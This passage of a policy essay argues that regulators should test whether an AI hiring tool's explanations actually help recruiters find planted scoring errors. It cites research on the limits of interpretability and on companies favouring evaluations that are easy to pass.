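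*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct language models' errors even when the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly. It concludes that regulators should ask for empirical evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct mistakes, instead of assuming that it does.

An authority could apply that standard to the tool that scored Nadia's job application by planting 50 errors in its scores and asking recruiters to find them, with only some recruiters given explanations. If recruiters found 20 errors without explanations and 21 with them, the explanations would barely help, however clear they looked. If they found 40 with them, the authority would have a good reason to accept the tool. The provider should not design this test alone, because *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*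 warns that companies may prefer evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Repeating the test on new versions each year would show whether providers stopped improving their explanations once an authority had accepted them.
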